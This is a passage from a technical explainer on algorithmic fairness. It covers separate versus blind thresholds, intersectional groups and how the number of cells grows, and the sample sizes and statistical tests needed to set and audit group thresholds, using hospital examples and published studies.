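The main legal reply is that the rule treats two people with identical files the same, whatever their race or sex, and that the organisation considers membership only while designing the rule. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that this fits the US Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results, but it left employers free to consider race when designing a fair test.

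This defence weakens as the features reveal more about group membership. US law also prohibits intentional discrimination through proxies, such as the literacy tests that once kept Black citizens from voting. If the features identify everyone's group, a blind rule can reproduce separate thresholds exactly, and Lipton and his co-authors see no reason for the law to treat it more leniently. Yang and colleagues mention legal concerns about altering a finished model's outputs and offer a version that changes the training instead. In theory both versions lead to the same decisions, so a court may not treat them differently.

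In the EU, the AI Act's exception for correcting bias suits a blind rule better than separate thresholds, because the organisation can delete the group labels once it has fitted the rule. However, using a model to estimate each new person's ethnicity might count as processing sensitive data.

A practical reply is that an organisation that can't apply separate thresholds should compare the fair blind rule with its real alternative, which is usually a common cut-off. In the worked example, replacing the common cut-off with the fair blind rule raises B's true positive rate by 14 percentage points, lowers A's by 6 and increases the total cost. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight the hospital gives to equality.

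An organisation can also limit the damage by restricting the group model to features that help to predict the outcome, which would exclude hair length. Without such a limit, it has an incentive to collect data that reveal little besides group, because such data make the rule work better. Before adopting a rule, it should use the tuning sample to count how many members of the disadvantaged group would lose a flag.

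### When features reveal little about the group

If, among people with the outcome, the features carried no information about group, any rule based on them would have equal true positive rates across groups and need no correction. Correction is difficult when the score differs between groups but no other feature helps tell them apart.

Suppose the hospital doesn't know which clinic its patients attend. The score is its only clue to membership, and very high scores are more common among sick people in A than in B. The lowest-cost rule that satisfies equal opportunity flags everyone who scores between 50 and 69 but only a random half of those who score 70 or more. It gives both groups a true positive rate of 60%, at a total cost of 400. This rule would be hard to defend, because it withholds help from half of the highest-risk patients. If a higher score must never reduce the chance of a flag,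 the hospital can equalise the rates only by giving everyone the same chance of a flag, whatever their score.

An unreliable group label can help in this situation if the hospital treats it as one more feature. The rule then gives the label only as much weight as its accuracy in the tuning sample justifies. Generali Lince and colleagues show that, for predicted amounts under demographic parity, such a rule falls between the blind rule, which it matches when the label is useless, and the rule for known membership, which it matches when the label is perfect.

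## How the number of thresholds grows with combined attributes

The rules described so far mostly divide people by one attribute at a time, but every patient or applicant has a race, a sex and an age. A system can treat all races alike and both sexes alike and still treat one combination of race and sex badly. Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who coined the term intersectionality for this overlap, showed in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) how US courts had failed Black women by examining race and sex separately.

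### Discrimination that separate checks miss

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women challenged the company's seniority-based layoffs. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and it laid off all those hired after 1970 during a recession. The court found no sex discrimination, because the company had hired white women before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and suggested that the women join another case against the company. It refused to let them sue specifically as Black women, because it feared creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

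Other courts made the opposite mistake. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), the plaintiff complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so the court would not let her represent all women or use figures for all women. The figures for Black women alone covered so few people that promoting two more would have met the expected number. In *Payne v. Travenol*, a court found extensive racial discrimination at a factory but compensated only Black women, because it thought the two Black women who had sued could not represent Black men.

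Crenshaw concludes that Black women sometimes experience discrimination much as white women do, sometimes much as Black men do, sometimes as the combined effect of both, and sometimes in ways specific to Black women. Checking for discrimination by race and by sex separately can miss the last kind entirely.

The best-known early case in machine learning is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems' error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, but never more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

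Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example of what separate checks can hide. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a rule accepts every Black man and every white woman but nobody else:

| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
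| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rule accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity for both attributes. If the outcome is equally common in all four cells, the rule also satisfies equal opportunity for both. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering" and found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data.

If thresholds set for each combination of race and sex give every combination the same true positive rate, both sexes and both races must have that rate too. The rate for women, for example, is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and white women, so if those two rates are equal, the rate for women is the same.

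### Two cut-offs for one person

An organisation might hope to avoid separate thresholds for each cell by adjusting for race and then for sex. To see what happens, let group A in the earlier worked example be white patients and group B be Black patients, and suppose the score misses more sick men than sick women:

| | Sick people | Flagged at 60 | Flagged at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 60 | 54 | 56 |
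| White men | 40 | 26 | 34 |
| Black women | 40 | 28 | 32 |
| Black men | 60 | 32 | 48 |

Equal opportunity by race requires a cut-off of 60 for white patients and 50 for Black patients, as before. Equal opportunity by sex requires 60 for women and 50 for men. A Black woman therefore has two conflicting cut-offs, 50 by race and 60 by sex. A white man also has two, 60 by race and 50 by sex.

| Cut-offs | True positive rate (white, Black) | True positive rate (women, men) |
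|---|---|---|
| 60 for everyone | 80%, 60% | 82%, 58% |
| By race | 80%, 80% | 86%, 74% |
| By sex | 88%, 76% | 82%, 82% |
| By race, then 10 points lower for men | 88%, 84% | 86%, 86% |

If the hospital adjusts for race and then replaces those cut-offs with the ones for sex, a 12-point gap between the races returns. It could instead keep the cut-offs for race and lower every man's by another 10 points. Black men would then have a cut-off of 40, and in this example the hospital would flag 52 of them. The sexes would now match, but the hospital would find eight more white patients and only four more Black ones, so a 4-point gap between the races would open.

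If the hospital solved for both adjustments together, it would equalise only the overall rates for each race and each sex. To bring all four subgroups to 80%, it would need a cut-off of 50 for Black women and Black men, one between 50 and 60 for white men, and one above 60 for white women.

*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) measured how often correcting for one protected attribute widens the fairness gap for another. It tested 11 fairness methods on five datasets, each with two yes-or-no protected attributes, using four kinds of model and three measures of fairness. On average, correcting for one attribute widened the gap for the other in 57.5% of cases. The equalised odds method of Hardt and his co-authors did so in 22.5% of cases, the lowest rate of the 11, and rarely by much. In the worked example, too, adjusting for race happens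 to narrow the gap between the sexes.

The figure for reject option, which changes borderline predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group, was 85%. Chen, Sarro and colleagues explain that white women and non-white men often have borderline predictions, because each belongs to one favoured and one disfavoured group. When the method corrects for sex, it helps the white women and harms the non-white men, which widens the gap between races.

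They also applied each method to both attributes at once. The equalised odds method then narrowed the largest gap between cells in 85% of cases, and it reduced accuracy no more than correcting for one attribute did. But even with only four cells, it reduced the largest gap in true positive rates by just 3.7 percentage points on average.

### Counting the cells

The number of cells is the product of the numbers of values that the attributes can take:

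number of cells = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

With k yes-or-no attributes, there are 2ᵏ thresholds, so each new attribute doubles the number. Attributes with more values increase it faster. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) consider six attributes that a European audit might have to cover: three with two values each, gender with three, ethnic background with nine and nationality with 12.

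The table also gives the size of the linear program for equalised odds when a model outputs only yes-or-no decisions. The program has two unknowns for each cell and two equations for every cell after the first.

| Attributes | Cells | Unknowns | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no attribute | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Two yes-or-no attributes | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Three yes-or-no attributes | 8 | 16 | 14 |
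| Three yes-or-no attributes and gender | 24 | 48 | 46 |
| The same four, ethnic background and nationality | 2,592 | 5,184 | 5,182 |

The last row leaves out age, and adding five age bands would raise the number of cells to 12,960. Categories in US surveys give similar totals. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) mentions 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which make 2,520 combinations.

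More detailed categories, like more attributes, increase the number of thresholds. If the Boston emergency department that Movva and colleagues studied set a threshold for each combination of race and sex, it would need 8 with four broad racial groups, but 52 with the 26 narrower ones. Setting each threshold also requires enough past cases.

### What the growth does to the calculation

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, offer a single method for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. It works whether or not group membership is an input to the decision rule. For equalised odds, the method uses a marker for every combination of group and outcome and finds the markers' weights by linear programming. They note that the numbers of markers, constraints and weights grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

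With 2,592 cells, there would be 5,184 markers. An attribute-blind rule would be especially hard to fit because it would need a model to estimate each person's probability of belonging to each combination.

Some of the growth is avoidable. Suppose the organisation wants no two cells' true positive rates to differ by more than 5 percentage points. Checking every pair of 2,592 cells takes about 3.4 million comparisons. The condition holds exactly when some central value lies within 2.5 points of every cell's rate, so Xian and Zhao have the program compute a central value and compare each cell with it, which takes 2,592 comparisons.

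Modern software can solve a program with a few thousand unknowns without serious difficulty. Equal opportunity is even easier to compute, because the hospital can find each cell's cut-off separately once it has chosen a common true positive rate. But 30 yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion cells, which is too many to list in practice.

For equalised odds, the quality of the solution becomes a problem much sooner. The cell with the least accurate scores limits how accurate decisions can be in all the others, and the scores in the worst of 2,592 cells are likely to be far less accurate than those in the worse of two groups. The rule would then have to make many more decisions at random in the other cells to match the worst cell's error rates.

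Wu and colleagues warn that a thousand or more constraints could leave no solution. That can happen with fixed cut-offs, but not if decisions can be randomised. Flagging everyone with the same probability always equalises the rates, although such a rule is useless.

Treating the groups as overlapping, so that a Black woman counts once among Black people and once among women, can keep the program small. The six attributes in the European example then give 30 groups instead of 2,592 cells. In Xian and Zhao's method for demographic parity, each person's threshold becomes a common starting level plus one adjustment for each of their attributes. The program computes all the adjustments together, which avoids the conflict that arises from making them one at a time. But it guarantees parity only for each attribute separately, so the rule that accepts only Black men and white women would still pass.

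Another way is to add constraints only where they are needed. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues do this in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026). They train a model without fairness constraints and find the combination of attributes it treats worst. If the gap is too large, they add a constraint for that combination and solve the problem again. The process often stops after fewer than 10 constraints. However, it produces a new model, so it can't help an organisation that controls only the cut-off. Its measure of unfairness also gives small groups less weight.

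Even finding the worst-treated group can be difficult. If there are few enough groups to list, a computer can check them one by one. Kearns and colleagues prove that when there are too many to list, the search is as hard as a learning problem that no fast method solves in every case, even if the groups have simple definitions. They also show that ordinary learning methods can often do the search well enough in practice.

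Several remedies cannot handle many cells. Wu and colleagues point out that many methods assume just two groups, one privileged and one not. Reject option requires choosing which group to favour, and the choice is unclear for someone whom the model favours by sex but not by race. When Chen, Sarro and colleagues applied it to two attributes at once, it narrowed the largest gap between cells in only 6.7% of cases. Arévalo and Oliva's averaging method and Awasthi and his co-authors' theorem are also limited to two groups.

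### Which combinations should count

No organisation can equalise error rates for every conceivable group because, as Kearns and colleagues observe, the people a model misclassifies are also a group, with an error rate of 100%. Someone therefore has to decide which groups matter before looking at the errors.

Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that an organisation faces a dilemma when deciding how finely to divide groups. If it keeps dividing them, it ends up with individuals, and comparing individuals doesn't reveal racism or sexism. If it stops earlier, its choice of groups may be as arbitrary as checking race and sex separately.

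In one of Kong's examples, a company's hiring model learns from past employees that Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities do better than Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. It isn't obvious whether the second group needs protection or the pattern is a coincidence.

An organisation could limit itself to attributes that the law protects, so that it isn't choosing the list for its own convenience. Kong objects that the law changes slowly. Protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly recent, and people suffered discrimination on those grounds long before they had legal protection. The list also leaves open how many ethnic backgrounds to distinguish and how many attributes to combine.

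Another option is to set separate thresholds only for groups with enough data for a reliable estimate. This is sensible, since a threshold based on too little data would be little better than a guess. But the amount of data is a poor guide to who deserves protection, because a group may be rare in the records due to past exclusion. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, share this concern and recommend involving more of the affected people in choosing the groups, rather than relying on whichever groups a computer can identify efficiently.

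One possible compromise is to stop at pairs of attributes. In the European example, the 15 pairs of attributes define 327 groups, such as Roma women or gay Germans. An auditor can check 327 groups much more easily than 2,592. But each person belongs to 15 of them, so setting thresholds for pairs would bring back the problem of conflicting cut-offs on a larger scale. Pairs are therefore more useful for finding gaps than for setting thresholds.

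Local knowledge can further narrow the choice of groups. Himmelreich and colleagues cite discrimination against Roma people in Hungary's housing market, people of North African origin in France's labour market, and people of African descent in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. A Hungarian landlord's screening tool and a French employer's hiring model should therefore start with different groups. Interviews like those Mahamadou and colleagues held at Stanford's hospitals can also reveal groups missing from the usual list of protected attributes.

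Even well-chosen combinations may use categories that leave some people out. Kong describes the experience of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar, with body scanners at US airports. The operator has to press a button for male or female, and the scanner compares the passenger's body with a standard shape for that sex. Costanza-Chock's body matches neither shape, so either button leads to an alarm and a further search. An auditor who compared false alarms for women and men would miss this problem, because the system doesn't record who is nonbinary. Adding a third category would reveal the problem, but to fix it, the scanner would also need to stop relying on two standard body shapes.

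Kong's broader objection is that intersectionality concerns how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together, not the division of people into ever smaller groups. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of research on AI fairness, makes the same objection. Face recognition, for example, may have high error rates for Black women because the training photographs mostly show white people and men. Changing a threshold does not affect the causes Kong gives for that imbalance: the assumptions of the people who collect photographs, the pressure on low-paid workers to follow instructions, and the lack of Black women among developers.

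The objection is especially strong when discrimination has shaped the outcome being predicted. Kong's imaginary company counts employees as successful if they stayed for at least four years and won a promotion. It hardly ever promoted Asian women, and many of them left. Equal opportunity would require the model to select the same share of successful people from every cell, but only the few Asian women the company had promoted would count as successful. The thresholds could satisfy the criterion exactly while the company continued to overlook capable Asian women.

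Equal selection rates would not satisfy Kong either. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy programme. Admitting a third of each group means admitting 10 white men and 1 Black woman, which preserves the existing imbalance in the field. Kong argues that fairness may require a higher admission rate for the Black women. That would also be separate treatment, with its legal difficulties, and Kong does not say how much higher the rate should be.

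Dividing people into cells can still help reveal these deeper causes. Buolamwini and Gebru needed separate error rates for darker-skinned women to show how badly the commercial systems served them. Similarly, a company that compared promotion rates by race and sex together could discover that it was passing over Asian women. The remedy would then be to change how it promotes people rather than its hiring cut-off.

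## How many cases each threshold needs

Even when an organisation has chosen its groups and knows who belongs to each, it can only estimate where the thresholds should lie. If its records contain too few positives (people who had the outcome) from a group, that group's threshold can look right on the tuning sample but be wrong for new patients.

### Why a threshold misses its target

Suppose a hospital has records of 20 positive cases from one group and wants to flag 80% of that group's future positive cases. It sets the threshold at the 16th-highest score, which flags exactly 80% of the recorded cases. Another 20 positive cases from the same group would have had a different 16th-highest score, and so a different threshold.

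Replacing each patient's score with a rank shows how much the true rate varies. A patient's rank is the share of all the group's positives, past and future, who score at least as high. A randomly chosen positive is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1, so the 20 patients' ranks are like 20 numbers drawn uniformly at random from that range. The threshold's true positive rate is the rank of the patient whose score sets it, which is the 16th smallest of the 20 numbers. The rate therefore varies by the same amount however the scores are distributed, although the threshold itself moves by fewer points from one sample to the next if many people have similar scores.

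Statisticians call sorted values order statistics and know exactly how they behave. If the threshold is the k-th highest score among m positives, the true rate follows a Beta(k, m + 1 − k) distribution, with

average = k / (m + 1)

variance = k(m + 1 − k) / [(m + 1)² (m + 2)]

When m is large and p is the target rate, k/m, the standard error (the usual size of a chance error) is close to

√[p(1 − p)/m]

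With 20 positives and a target of 80%, the standard error of a group's measured rate is about 9 points. With 100 positives, as in each group of the earlier worked example, it is 4 points. The gap between two such groups includes the error from both, so its standard error is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. Even if both groups had a measured rate of 80%, their true rates could still be 11 points apart, which is about two standard errors.

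*FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) uses the Beta distribution to choose thresholds. For each pair of candidate thresholds, the method calculates the probability that the true gap between two groups exceeds a chosen limit. It discards pairs for which this probability is too high and keeps the most accurate remaining pair. The calculation is exact only if no scores are tied, and it assumes that the positives on file are independent draws from the population to which the threshold will be applied.

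Hospital records often break the independence assumption because the same patient can appear more than once. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) includes an audit of a diabetes dataset that compared true positive rates by race. The groups compared had 43 and 31 readmitted visits, which came from only 38 and 24 patients. The audit required at least 30 positives and 30 negatives per group, counting visits rather than patients. If both rates were near 80%, a 95% interval for the gap would extend about 18 percentage points either way, even before allowing for repeat visits.

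### From a standard error to a sample size

To keep a group's true rate within e of its target in 95% of samples, the hospital needs about

m = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For a target of 80% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 246 positives. At a base rate of 20%, the hospital needs 1,230 records for the group, and at a base rate of 5% it needs 4,920. Halving the margin quadruples these counts. Keeping two groups within 5 points of each other, rather than each within 5 points of the target, takes 492 positives per group.

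For the 24 cells formed by three yes-or-no attributes and gender, the hospital needs about 29,500 records if the cells are all the same size, which they rarely are. If the smallest cell holds 0.5% of the population, an ordinary sample must contain about 246,000 records to include 1,230 from that cell. If the hospital can find members of the smallest cell directly, it could collect extra records for them alone and would need far fewer records in total.

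Equalised odds also requires enough people without the outcome in every cell. At a base rate of 20%, they outnumber people with the outcome four to one, so the number of people with the outcome is usually still the limiting factor.

### Twenty-four estimates at once

If each of 24 independent cells has a 95% chance of having its rate fall within 5 points of its target, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among the cells. Each cell then has a 0.2% chance of missing, so the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.08 and m rises from 246 to about 607.

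The expected gap between the highest and lowest of 24 such estimates is about 3.9 standard errors. In this table, every cell has a rate of 80% on the tuning sample and a base rate of 20%:

| Positives per cell | Standard error | Expected true gap between best and worst cells | Records for 24 equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 points | 35 points | 2,400 |
| 100 | 4 points | 16 points | 12,000 |
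| 246 | 2.6 points | 10 points | 29,520 |
| 607 | 1.6 points | 6 points | 72,840 |

A hospital with 20 positives per cell could therefore report perfect equality across 24 cells while flagging perhaps 60% of sick people in one cell and 95% in another. It would have to check the thresholds on fresh records to detect the difference.

The correction grows slowly with the number of cells. Each of the 2,592 cells in the European example would need about 1,170 positives, less than twice what each would need with 24 cells. But with so many cells, the total becomes unmanageable, at roughly 15 million records even if all the cells were the same size.

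Chance also distorts audits of thresholds that an organisation already uses. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided equally into anything from 5 to 150 groups. Every common summary of the differences between groups, including the gap between best and worst, came out too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model that treated everyone equally would thus appear less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands. For one summary, the variance of the groups' rates, the size of the error is known:

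expected variance of observed rates = true variance + average squared standard error

An auditor can subtract the last term. If 24 cells each have 20 positives and a true rate of 80%, the observed rates will have a standard deviation of about 9 points, and subtracting the term will, on average, remove all of this variation.

Putting an interval around the corrected figure is harder, because the usual method, bootstrapping, adds noise of its own when it draws new samples from the existing records and recalculates the figure for each. When Lum and her co-authors simulated 100 groups with identical true rates, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero in 1,000 attempts. After a second correction for the added noise, they contained it more than 99% of the time. On the Adult census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates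 by race and by age, but the doubly corrected intervals did not rule out equal rates.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to bound many groups' performance at the same time. According to *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025), this lets an auditor flag groups for which a model performs poorly and certify groups for which it performs acceptably.

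### Missing and guessed attributes multiply the problem

A record is useful for an intersectional threshold only if it contains every attribute that defines the cell. If an organisation has recorded each of three attributes for 80% of people, and the blanks are independent, only 0.8³, or 51%, of records are complete. It would then need about 480,000 records to get the required 246,000 complete ones. The complete share would be 80% if the same people left all three questions blank, and only 40% if nobody left more than one blank. These calculations assume that complete records are typical of their cell, which is often untrue.

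Guessing the missing attributes keeps every record but puts many people in the wrong cell. If three attributes are each guessed correctly 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, only 73% of people end up in the right cell. The errors distort small cells most. Suppose a cell holds 0.5% of the population, and the misplaced 27% of people are spread evenly over the other 23 cells. The small cell keeps 0.37% of the population and gains 1.17% from elsewhere, so only about a quarter of the people labelled as belonging to it actually do. If its true positive rate is 60% and everyone else's is 80%, the measured rate for the labelled cell will be about 75%, which shrinks the apparent gap from 20 points to 5. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 16 times as many cases, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

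More data would reduce the sampling error but leave this bias in place. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) compares the two kinds of error for groups inferred from names and addresses, and proposes a limit on the bias that depends on the analyst's assumptions. In its simulations, the true bias stayed within that limit under fairly modest assumptions. An organisation still has to add the sampling error to the limit.

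### One thresholding tool on eight evaluations

Narla's tests of Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer show how small groups can affect a real evaluation. The eight evaluations cover criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care, education and a benchmark collection. Two use the same law school file, so there are seven independent sources of data. In the tally given earlier, which counts each combination of dataset and model as one case, the tool narrowed 9 of 14 large gaps in the share flagged (above 20 points) and widened 3 of 4 small ones (below 5 points).

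Four of the five failures among the large gaps came from COMPAS and a US census sample. COMPAS's test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the census test set included five Alaska Native respondents. Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, however small they were, so one changed decision about one Asian defendant could move it by 14 points. Narla then repeated the measurement using only groups with at least 30 test records:

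| Dataset and model | All groups: gap before, after | Groups of 30 or more: gap before, after |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5, 71.4 | 38.5, 18.7 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8, 71.4 | 20.2, 16.3 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 85.7, 57.1 | 36.1, 20.0 |
| Census, logistic regression | 30.1, 34.8 | 30.1, 11.4 |
| Census, random forest | 29.0, 19.3 | 27.6, 17.7 |
| Census, gradient boosting | 30.2, 37.3 | 30.2, 7.8 |

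The tool now narrowed the gap in all six cases, raising the overall tally from 9 of 14 to 13 of 14. Counting the law school file only once changes the tally to 10 of 11 or 11 of 12, depending on which version Narla keeps.

The fifth failure was a random forest that predicted students' results, where the gap between the sexes grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points. Narla had set the thresholds on the training records, which a random forest can almost memorise. Its scores are much more accurate for those records than for new people, so thresholds that suit the training records don't suit new people. When Narla set the thresholds on records kept out of training, the gap fell to 0.7 points. The file has only 395 students, so some of that near-perfect result must be luck. The same change also helped a random forest on medical survey data, where the gap fell from 8.6 to 3.7 points instead of rising to 25.3.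 Logistic regression and gradient boosting memorise less, and held-out records helped them less on these two datasets, perhaps because fewer records remained for training.

Neither check explains why the tool widened some gaps that were already small. On farm loans, compared by type of business, the gap rose from 0.5 to 1.6 points with one model and from 0.9 to 3.1 with another. On consumer loans, it rose from 1.8 to 1.9 with one model and fell from 2.4 to 1.8 with the other. Chance probably contributed, since new thresholds can do little to narrow a small gap, but errors in setting them can easily widen it. The tool also changed how many people the models flagged, because Narla had asked it to maximise balanced accuracy, whereas the original models used an ordinary cut-off. With gradient boosting, the share of farm loans predicted to default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, and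 rates in that range vary more from sample to sample than rates near 2%.

This change of objective also makes some of the successes look worse. For consumer loans, gradient boosting had flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the adjustment the ratio was almost exactly 1, because the rule predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quartile, twice the true default rate.

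When Narla aimed for equalised odds instead of demographic parity, the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates narrowed in 15 of the 21 combinations in the main results. A minimum of 30 records protects error rates less than it protects the share flagged, because at a base rate of 20%, 30 records may include only six positives.

Narla recommends measuring the gap before adjusting anything, then checking the result on groups of adequate size. This is sensible for judging the tool, but it leaves out the eight COMPAS defendants in the smallest groups. Readers cannot tell from the study whether those defendants' new thresholds were fair.

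### The resolution limit

For any group size there is a smallest gap that the data can reliably reveal. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls this the resolution limit. For two groups with m positives each and true positive rates near p, it is roughly

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √[2p(1 − p)/m]

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. At a rate of 80%, detecting a gap of 16 points takes about 100 positives per group, and detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 1,000.

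Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, apply this formula to simulated hospital data, with 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases. They compare patients by 15 attributes and three combinations of attributes. The gap here is again the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, and the last column counts the diseases for which the gap was statistically significant:

| Attribute | Positives in smallest cell | Average gap | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
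|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance together | 3 | 70 points | 102 points | Not tested |
| Insurance | 39 | 51 points | 29 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 9 | 27 points | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 123 | 19 points | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 11 points | 33 points | 0 of 16 |

Race had a larger gap than food security, but the evidence for it was weaker because one racial group had only about nine positives. For race and insurance together, the smallest detectable gap exceeds 100 points, the largest gap possible, so by this measure no gap could be established. The result for age is the easiest to misread, because an auditor who saw no significant gap for any disease might conclude that the model treated all ages alike, when the sample could not have revealed a gap of less than about 33 points. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the number of positives and the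 smallest detectable gap beside every result.

Separate thresholds can still help when the gap is much larger than the sampling error. Roy and colleagues set them by type of insurance, where gaps averaged about 50 points. On new data, the gap narrowed in all 48 runs, by 28.5 points on average. For diabetes, it fell from 54 to 24 points. With so few positives in the smallest cell, sampling error probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. The patients were simulated, with large gaps built in, so the experiment doesn't show how often gaps in real hospitals are much larger than the sampling error.

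### Tests that adapt to group size

Auditors often call a model unfair when the gap between groups exceeds a fixed limit, such as 10 points, regardless of group size. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose testing instead whether chance could explain the gap. Their procedure compares a group with everyone else, using one of two tests.

The check first counts four sets of people: flagged and unflagged members of the group, and flagged and unflagged people outside it. If every count is at least 30, it divides the observed gap by its standard error and reports a violation when the result is above 1.96 or below -1.96. This is a Wald test, which relies on averages over large samples following a bell curve.

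If any count is below 30, the bell curve may be a poor approximation, so the procedure uses a Bayesian test. The test starts by treating every possible split of the population among the four sets as equally plausible, then updates those plausibilities with the actual counts. It draws many random splits from the updated distribution, calculates the gap in each, and finds the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. If that range excludes zero, the test reports a violation. As samples grow, the two tests give the same answer.

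Both tests also work for true positive rates if the auditor counts only people with the outcome. The paper's examples mostly concern the share of people who get an unfavourable decision. If 30% of the population gets one, a group of 10 needs at least 6 unfavourable decisions before the test can find that the model disadvantages it. If half of the population gets one, the group needs 9. If 90% does, even a group in which everyone gets an unfavourable decision must have at least 35 members. No result from a smaller group could count as evidence against the model, and Ferrara and colleagues call this range the "no-power" zone.

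Tests of the procedure on COMPAS and Adult used 20 random splits of each dataset into training and test records. For one small COMPAS group, a fixed limit of 10 points would have indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, while the new procedure found no significant gap in any. For a large group in Adult, the gap fell below the fixed limit but was too consistent to be chance.

Significance alone can mislead in very large groups, where even a trivial gap is statistically significant. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) suggests reporting the "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. An interval from 4 to 26 points has an excess of 4 points, and one from −3 to 33 has an excess of zero, although the best estimate is 15 points in both cases. An excess of zero may mean that the model is fair or that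 the group is too small to tell.

Another way to allow for small groups is to multiply each gap by the group's share of the population, as Kearns and his co-authors do. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people most likely to need protection. With a limit of 1 point, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population could never fail the test, even if the model misclassified all of its members and no one else.

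One recommendation is to decide who bears the burden of proof. An "optimist" presumes that the model performs well enough for every group until the data show otherwise, while a "pessimist" presumes that it does not. Suppose a hospital wants a true positive rate of at least 75% in every group, and the model flagged 16 of the 20 positive cases in one group. A margin of 1.64 standard errors is about 15 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 95%. The optimist approves the model because that range includes rates above 75%, and the pessimist rejects it because the range also includes rates below 75%. With 246 positive cases and the same 80% rate, the lower limit rises to 76% and both approve.

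Under the optimist's rule, a hospital with very few records will almost always pass. The pessimist's rule gives the hospital a reason to collect more records, but it may also block a useful model because some group is rare. The pessimist's rule seems more suitable when the hospital claims that its thresholds have equalised the rates, since the burden of proof is then on the hospital.

### What published guarantees require

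The sample sizes above come from approximations that work well in ordinary cases. Researchers have also proved guarantees that hold for any distribution of scores, but the numbers in those guarantees range from far too small to far too large for practical planning.

Li and his co-authors prove that their method can find thresholds for two groups if each has at least

log(δ/2) / log(1 − α)

positives, where α is the permitted gap in true positive rates and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. If both are 5%, each group needs 72. This is much lower than the 492 that the approximation gives for a gap of 5 points at a rate of 80%, because the theorem promises only that some suitable pair of thresholds exists. With 72 positives, the pair it guarantees puts each threshold at the highest score among the group's positives. Both groups then have almost the same true positive rate because the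 rule flags almost nobody.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, consider an auditor who wants to distinguish a rule with no gap in error rates from one with a gap of at least α. The auditor measures the gap on a sample and checks whether it is more than half of α. This gives the right answer with probability above 1 − δ if the sample size is greater than

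16 × log(32/δ) / (α² × P)

where P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. For a gap of 10 points and a 5% chance of error, the sample must include more than 10,000 people from that combination. The usual approximation suggests about 500 when rates are near 80%. The theorem asks for so much more because it covers every possible case and uses generous constants. It assumes two groups, independent records, and a rule that the auditor did not choose using the same sample.

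Woodworth and his co-authors also give an extreme example of why small samples rarely allow exact equality without randomisation. If one group has two positives and the other has three, the rates match only if the rule flags all the positives or none.

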